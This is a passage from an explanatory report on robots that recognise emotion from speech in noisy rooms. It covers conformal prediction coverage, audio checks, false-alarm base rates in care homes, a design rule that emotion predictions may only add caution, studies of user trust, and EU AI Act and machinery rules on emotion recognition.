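With nine calibration clips and $\alpha=0.2$, $\hat q$ is the eighth-smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every emotion with a probability of at least 30%. A clip with 45% for anger, 35% for happiness, 15% for neutral and 5% for sadness gets the set "anger or happiness".

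If the new clip comes from the same source as the nine others, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. In eight of the ten cases, the score is no larger than $\hat q$, so the set contains the correct emotion at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

A weak model needs large prediction sets to meet the coverage guarantee. Yu and colleagues trained five small networks on IEMOCAP that classified only 32% to 43% of test clips correctly. At 90% coverage, the sets from three of them contained an average of 4.0 to 4.6 of the six emotions. On TESS, a corpus of two actresses with four shared emotions, some of the networks output all four every time, which is always correct but gives a robot no information.

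The ranking argument does not hold under noise. If a fan lowers the probability of the correct emotion on most clips, the noisy clips tend to score higher than the quiet calibration clips. In the nine-clip example, if noise pushes half of the new scores above 0.7, coverage drops from 80% to 50% without any warning to the robot. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues calibrated on IEMOCAP and tested on TESS, coverage fell below the target.

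They propose a version that compares each new clip with five calibration clips at a time, and report that it restores coverage. But by their formula, the test value for an emotion can never exceed 6, and the method excludes an emotion only if its value reaches $1/\alpha$. For any target above about 83% coverage, $1/\alpha$ is more than 6, so the set always contains every emotion. After each clip, the method also updates itself with the correct label, which a robot doesn't have.

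Recalibrating with labelled clips from the robot's own room would restore the usual coverage guarantee for that room. The guarantee would still apply only on average over all clips, so coverage could be 95% for most of a household and much lower for one person.

### Checks on the sound itself

A robot can run simpler checks before it tries to recognise emotion. Schrüfer and colleagues found that softmax entropy failed both on recordings without speech and in heavy noise. This suggests that such checks are still needed, although they conclude that entropy reduces the need for them.

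The system can estimate the SNR by comparing the sound level during speech with the level in the pauses. This catches loud fans and distant speakers, but not echo, which dies away with the speech and can look like part of it. The SNR below which a prediction should be treated as unreliable depends on the recogniser, because older networks lost much of their accuracy at 20 dB while the robust wav2vec 2.0 lost almost none.

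Using the SNR to correct the confidence seems less promising than using it to reject clips. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) gave a speech recogniser the true SNR of each utterance, but calibration improved only slightly and inconsistently, probably because the spectrogram already contained that information.

Speech detection rejects motors, music and silence, which most methods in the comparison failed to flag. However, it accepts speech from a television, and it may reject a sob or a sigh, which carries emotion but no words. An overlapping-speech detector flags a user talking over the television but misses the television when it is the only voice. A microphone array can help in that case by checking whether the sound comes from where the person is standing.

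Noise from the robot's own movements is the easiest disturbance to detect, because its controller already records when each joint moves. The robot can discard the audio recorded during a movement or wait for the motor to stop. This method misses constant fan noise and any noise the robot doesn't make itself.

Each check also rejects some usable speech. If four checks each wrongly reject 10% of good utterances, independently, about 66% of good utterances pass all four. Some speakers and emotions may be rejected more than others, since an SNR threshold rejects quiet voices first and sad speech is often quiet.

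An unfamiliar speaker in a quiet room passes all of these checks. Alhinti and colleagues' recordings of the woman with severe dysarthria would have a high SNR, clear speech, one voice and no motor noise. A recogniser trained on listeners' labels could still label her as sad with high confidence when she is happy, and all the models in an ensemble trained on the same labels might give the same wrong answer.

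A robot could compare a new voice with those in the training corpus and lower its confidence if none is similar. But the emotion in an unusual voice isn't always hard to recognise. Published tests of this check in emotion recognition are hard to find, as are tests of overlap detection and motor records.

Developers can at least measure calibration separately for each held-out speaker, because an average can hide poor calibration for one person. Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time for nine speakers but 30% of the time for the tenth. Its accuracy over all ten is 84%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.06, about the same as the best result on CREMA-D.

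## When is it safe for a robot to act on a predicted emotion?

How much a wrong prediction matters depends on what the robot does with it. A robot that plays a cheerful song to someone who is already cheerful has done no harm. In other uses mistakes cost more, and missing an emotion has different consequences from predicting one that isn't there:

| Use | The robot misses the emotion | The robot predicts an emotion that isn't there |
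|---|---|---|
| Detecting distress in a care home | Nobody comes to help | Staff check on a calm resident, and in time stop responding |
| Calming a person or handing over to a human | An upset person has to keep talking to a machine | A contented person gets soothed, or waits for a colleague they don't need |
| Adjusting therapy or teaching | The exercise continues although the person is frustrated | The exercise gets easier for no reason |
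| Slowing down near a frightened worker | The robot keeps its normal speed | The work takes longer |

Abstaining when calibrated confidence is low removes some of these mistakes, but the robot still needs a rule for the predictions it keeps.

### What recent robots have demonstrated

Some robots that their makers call emotionally aware are already in use or on show, but the public evidence covers the robots' expressions better than their ability to recognize emotion.

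Engadget's *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* describes the Yansyn-X2, made by the Chinese company Yanxi Technology. In footage from a 2026 conference in Shanghai, a demonstrator asks the robot to shed tears, and a tear rolls down its face a few seconds later. The company says an algorithm analyses the context and tone of a conversation to decide when an emotional response is appropriate. The footage doesn't test that claim, because the robot could have responded to the words of the request alone.

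A team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan claims that its system recognises seven basic emotions with an average accuracy of 95% "in real-world scenarios", according to ECNS, a Chinese state news site. The figure is for facial expressions, and the article doesn't describe the test data. Dozens of schools already use the system as a psychological consultant that adjusts its feedback to students' facial expressions. The team is also testing robots as companions for older people who live alone. ECNS gives no results from either use.

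*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes the commercial robot Pepper as designed to recognise emotions, but a hidden operator controlled it in the paper's experiment. The android ERICA, which talked with visitors at the Osaka Expo, chose its sympathetic phrases based on a transcript. Neither example shows a robot recognising emotion from the voice in a noisy room and acting on it correctly.

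### Rare distress and false alarms

Suppose a care robot hears 1,000 utterances, and the speaker is distressed in 10 of them. In a quiet room, its recogniser detects 80% of the distressed utterances (its sensitivity) and correctly labels 90% of the others as not distressed (its specificity). Noise reduces these rates to 40% and 80%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any recogniser.

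| | Quiet | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed utterances detected | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False alarms | 99 of 990 | 198 of 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.6% |
| UAR | 85% | 60% |

Even in the quiet room, about 12 of every 13 alarms are false, and in the noisy room 49 of every 50 are. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they need about three and a half hours to find eight distressed utterances in the quiet room and nearly seven hours to find four in the noisy one.

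Accuracy hides this because nearly all the utterances are calm: a program that never raises an alarm would be 99% accurate. UAR exposes that program, which would score 50%, but it gives no hint of how many alarms are false. That depends on how common distress is. If $\pi$ is the share of distressed utterances, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

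If half the clips in a test set contained distressed speech, 89% of the same quiet-room recogniser's alarms would be correct. In many corpora, the proportion of distressed speech is closer to half than to the proportion in a care home.

Even if recognition improved to 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, only 16% of alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 80% sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.2%.

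The robot could wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If 10 out of 1,000 pairs of utterances had distress in both utterances, and the recogniser's errors were independent, the quiet room would produce about 6 detections and 10 false alarms, which is much better than acting on a single alarm. The noisy room would produce about 2 detections and 40 false alarms. But errors on the same person in the same room aren't independent. If a fan or an unusual voice caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause the second as well.

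Whether a 7.5% chance of distress justifies a response depends on the response. Let $b$ be the benefit of responding to someone who is distressed and $c$ the cost of responding to someone who isn't. The robot should respond if the probability of distress $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the benefit is 20 and the penalty for asking "Do you need anything?" is 1, the threshold is 4.8%, so the robot should ask after an alarm in the quiet room but not in the noisy one. If the penalty for calling a nurse is 10, the threshold is 33%, and the robot shouldn't call after an alarm in either room. A robot can therefore ask a question based on a prediction that is too weak to justify calling a nurse. The person's answer then gives it better evidence for deciding whether to call someone.

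### Quiet sadness and false excitement

Noise can make a robot both miss distress and raise false alarms. On the iCub, sad speech was hard to recognise, while one network mostly overestimated arousal. A care robot with both faults would overlook a resident crying quietly and try to calm another who was calling cheerfully across the room.

When a robot misses a person's sadness, that person gets no help and often has no way of knowing that the robot should have noticed. Nobody complains, and the robot's log shows nothing unusual. People who speak softly when they are sad are also less likely to call for help, so they lose the most if staff rely on the robot.

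False predictions of excitement annoy people immediately, because the robot interrupts, slows down or calls someone, and the person can see that it has made a mistake. In a care home, false predictions of anger could also enter a resident's record and change how staff treat them. The errors may mostly affect the same few people, because recognisers are more accurate for some speakers than for others.

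People notice false alarms but rarely notice misses, so their complaints will lead developers to make the system less sensitive, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Developers can only find out how much sadness the system misses by labelling a random sample of the utterances after which the robot did nothing.

### Adding caution without removing protection

These numbers support a simple design rule: a predicted emotion may add caution but must never remove a protection. For a mobile robot, the rule can be written as

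$$v=\min(v_{\text{safe}},\,v_{\text{emotion}})$$

The speed $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest that the distance sensors allow, without using any emotion prediction, and $v_{\text{emotion}}$ is a limit that drops when someone sounds frightened. If the recogniser wrongly predicts calm, the robot moves as it would have without a recogniser, and if it wrongly predicts fear, the robot moves more slowly, so no recognition error can make the robot exceed $v_{\text{safe}}$.

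A robot that came closer to people who sounded relaxed would break the rule. A prediction of calm is weak evidence, especially in noise. In the example, 1% of all utterances are distressed. Among utterances that raise no alarm, the share is 0.2% in the quiet room and 0.75% in the noisy room, so staff in the noisy room can learn almost nothing from the absence of an alarm.

The rule also has to cover the people around the robot. If a care home cancels its night rounds because the robot is listening, it has removed a protection because of a prediction, even if the robot's software follows the rule.

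The main objection is that needless caution also does harm. Suppose a delivery robot drives at a quarter of its normal speed after every alarm. The journey takes 30% longer if false alarms affect 10% of the distance, and 60% longer if they affect 20%. Workers who find a robot too slow may switch the function off or work around it, so that it no longer protects anyone. A person whom the robot keeps wrongly treating as upset is also worse off.

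Caution can also be dangerous. A robot that stops while lifting someone out of bed leaves them hanging in the air, and one that backs away from a frightened person may remove their support. Developers therefore have to decide on the safe response for each task. During a lift, the robot should probably finish smoothly and then wait.

This objection affects how the rule should work but doesn't justify the opposite rule. The developer can limit the drawbacks of added caution by making the extra speed limit expire after a few seconds, letting the person cancel it by speaking or pressing a button, and capping how often it applies. Cancelling the limit only returns the robot to its normal protections, whereas a collision caused by a false prediction of calm can't be undone.

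Teaching and therapy fit the rule less well, because it is often unclear which action is the cautious one. Making an exercise easier whenever a child sounds frustrated may spare the child some stress or deprive them of practice they need. The robot can instead offer the child a choice, or report its observation to the therapist, without changing the exercise.

### How people react to a robot that misreads them

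*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) comes closest to testing what happens when a robot misreads an emotion. In a video-based survey, each of 133 participants saw a robot respond to a person's emotion in one of six combinations of response (accurate, inaccurate or neutral) and situation (positive or negative). Participants trusted the robot less when its empathy didn't match the person's emotional state. However, they were judging a filmed interaction, and being misread oneself may feel different.

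In the second study of *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a robot made a functional error, a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) interpreted the user's reaction, and the robot adapted its apology to the inferred emotion. Users strongly preferred the adapted apology. When the robot misread their emotions, most users with no experience of service robots still found the apology sincere. Some users, particularly those who had worked with robots before, found it disrespectful or patronising.

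No apology preserved trust in that study, because the functional failure itself mattered most. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in construction-style tasks, where trust dropped sharply after a failure and the robot's expressions restored only part of it. Participants became less willing to give the robot another task after as few as two errors. The study recommends that a robot switch to a safer mode or ask a human for confirmation after a set number of errors. A developer could apply the same rule to misread emotions.

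A robot's mistakes can do more harm when it behaves expressively. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had people talk and make decisions with the robot Pepper while they measured brain activity, the hormone oxytocin, reported trust and how often participants followed the robot's advice. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that all 50 participants were men. Half met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and half met one that said the same things without moving.

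After two error-free interactions, the robot began to make irrelevant remarks, argue illogically, interrupt and ask people to repeat themselves. Its influence on participants' decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust fell with both versions of the robot. With the expressive robot, brain activity rose in regions linked to reasoning about other people, and the loss of trust was more closely related to participants' later decisions.

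The robot's errors were breaches of conversational manners rather than misread emotions, so the size of the effect may not carry over. They also came last in every main session, when participants had already spent a long time with the robot. An additional analysis with the order varied gave only limited support for the link between brain, hormone and trust. Still, one of the errors was asking people to repeat themselves, which a cautious robot might do often in noise. Checking a doubtful prediction with the user is safer than acting on it, but it may also reduce trust.

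Users' trust isn't a reliable warning of a robot's errors either. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) compared younger and older adults whom a robot helped with bathing and feeding. Younger adults' trust fell significantly after errors in both tasks. It recovered in the bathing task, even though the errors continued, but not in the feeding task. Older adults' trust didn't change significantly when the robot made mistakes while feeding them. Their answers suggest that they often judged the robot on things unrelated to its performance. An older person may go on trusting a robot that regularly misreads them, so a care home can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that the robot works.

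Most experiments also shield participants from the errors that noise causes. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a hidden operator or a script usually prevents failures such as misheard speech and delayed replies. They ran an in-person pilot with an autonomous mobile robot. It is hard to find published studies in which people talk to a robot that misjudges their voice because of noise from its own fans.

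### Felt and expressed emotion

A recogniser can also correctly identify the emotion a voice expresses and still be wrong about what the speaker feels. Researchers disagree about how much a person's voice reveals about their feelings.

One side argues that the voice reveals emotion because fear and anger change breathing and muscle tension, which in turn change pitch, loudness and voice quality, partly outside the speaker's control. Juslin and Laukka (2003), in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression and found that people recognise emotions in the voice well above chance, even across cultures. Most of that speech was acted, however, so the review is good evidence that people convey and interpret emotion in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that a voice reveals emotions people aren't trying to convey.

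Others argue that expressions vary too much to be a reliable guide to emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on faces and concluded that people express the same emotion differently across cultures, situations and occasions, while the same expression can accompany different emotions. Voices may be more informative than faces, but they can mislead in similar ways. Nurses can sound calm when they are frightened, and polite guests can sound delighted by gifts they dislike. The IEMOCAP actors also often labelled the emotions in their own turns differently from the outside raters.

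Both positions allow that the voice probably gives some information about how aroused a person is, and less about which emotion they feel. Even a recogniser that perfectly predicted listeners' labels would repeat their mistakes, such as labelling the happy speech of the woman with severe dysarthria as sad.

A robot should conclude only that a person sounds upset, not that they are upset. "Do you need anything?" is a better question than "Why are you angry?" because it is still reasonable when the prediction is wrong.

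Recognizing an emotion correctly isn't enough for a robot to choose the right response. A frightened worker may be afraid of the robot, of a falling shelf or of losing their job, and slowing down helps only in the first case. An angry user might want an apology, a repair or to be left alone. More accurate recognition would also make the robot more intrusive, because people near it would find it harder to hide their feelings.

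### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The European Union regulates emotion recognition more directly than it regulates most functions of a robot. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. For a robot that predicts emotions from the voice, the main rules are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
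| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, lists the intrusiveness of such systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education among the reasons for the ban. Better accuracy wouldn't remove either concern. The recital gives therapeutic systems as an example of permitted medical use.

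The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban. Under these guidelines, as summarised in Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, and a school may not infer students' interest or attention, but detecting fatigue in pilots or drivers is allowed. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission reads the exception narrowly, so using a system to detect burnout or depression at work is still illegal.

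A teaching robot in an EU school is not allowed to make lessons easier on the grounds that a pupil sounds bored. *Teaching without emotions* notes that in education, probabilistic claims about a student's inner state directly affect the student's daily life. The school trials of the Wuhan system would be illegal in the EU unless the medical exception covered them.

Care homes are less straightforward, because residents live where other people work. A robot that listens for distress in residents will also hear the nurses. If it infers the nurses' emotions, it may be doing what the Act bans, so it would have to tell residents' voices from those of staff before predicting any emotions. The same applies to a cleaner in a private house.

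The ban doesn't cover everything a robot can learn from a voice. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the Commission counts concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not detecting their smile. Recital 18 of the Act treats detecting a raised voice or whispering the same way as detecting a smile. A robot that slows down whenever anyone nearby shouts doesn't need to infer fear. In a factory, this simpler design may provide most of the added caution without the legal problem or the unreliable prediction.

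### High-risk duties and transparency

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but generally counts as high-risk. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, applies that classification even to a system that infers a player's mood during a computer game. A provider can argue for an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, but must document why.

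The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, gives the amended dates. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices and toys. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A household robot sold in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as it is in use.

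Article 15, which contains the main duty on robustness, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its surroundings. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training, which is relevant to robots that adapt to unlabelled speech. Article 10 requires data that suit the setting where people will use the system.

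In principle, this rules out training on podcasts and declaring an accuracy measured on clean clips for a robot with loud fans. But the Act doesn't specify a minimum UAR, an SNR for testing, or a list of rooms or speakers. Technical standards are meant to supply these details, and recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in preparing them among the problems that led to the amendments. In the base-rate example, a provider could truthfully declare 90% accuracy even though 12 of 13 alarms would be false.

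Article 50, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires an organisation that uses emotion recognition to tell everyone exposed to it, clearly and no later than the first exposure. A robot in a lobby picks up people's voices before it greets them, so a spoken notice may come too late, and a sign at the door would be safer. Private households are exempt because the duty falls on professional users. The notice doesn't have to include how often the predictions are wrong.

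### Machinery law and robot standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers robots as machines. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable outside influences without creating a hazard, and its safety requirements also cover the psychological stress that working near a machine can cause. Manufacturers must therefore already consider workers' fear, but the regulation doesn't require robots to detect it. A manufacturer can reduce fear for everyone by making the robot move more slowly and predictably.

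The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's provisions apply. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this excludes the Act's technical obligations for such machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation for high-risk AI that works as a safety component. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, nobody knows whether they will include tests in noise.

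An emotion recogniser is a safety component under the amended definition if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. A system used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component, provided its failure is harmless. The failure of a recogniser that can only make the robot more cautious would be harmless, because the robot's other protections work without it.

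If a manufacturer designs the recogniser to slow a workplace robot merely to make workers more comfortable, it isn't a safety component, but the ban probably applies, because the Commission doesn't accept general wellbeing as a safety reason. If the recogniser is meant to prevent accidents, the exception may apply, but it then has a safety function and must meet much stricter requirements. It is also unclear which duties apply to a system that is high-risk both as emotion recognition and as a machine's safety component. There seems to be no published decision on such a robot yet.

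Manufacturers often show that a robot is safe by following international standards, which provide more detailed methods. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. It has no test for emotion recognition, but it requires a risk assessment and a stated reliability for each safety function, such as stopping when a person comes too close. A common level for robots, performance level d, allows on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That figure covers failures of the safety system's parts, not wrong classifications by a working system, so it can't be compared directly with a recogniser's error rate. Still, a function that misses two of ten frightened people in a quiet room clearly can't replace a distance sensor.

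ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and robots that physically assist people. Its 2014 edition excludes medical devices, so a therapy robot may need to meet other standards. ISO 13482 requires that a robot's wrong autonomous decisions cause no unacceptable risk of harm. A manufacturer can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. Limiting the effects is more realistic for predicted emotions because noise makes recognition much less accurate. The standard doesn't specify how accurate emotion predictions must be or which voices and noise levels to test, so the manufacturer has to choose the test conditions and justify them in its risk assessment.
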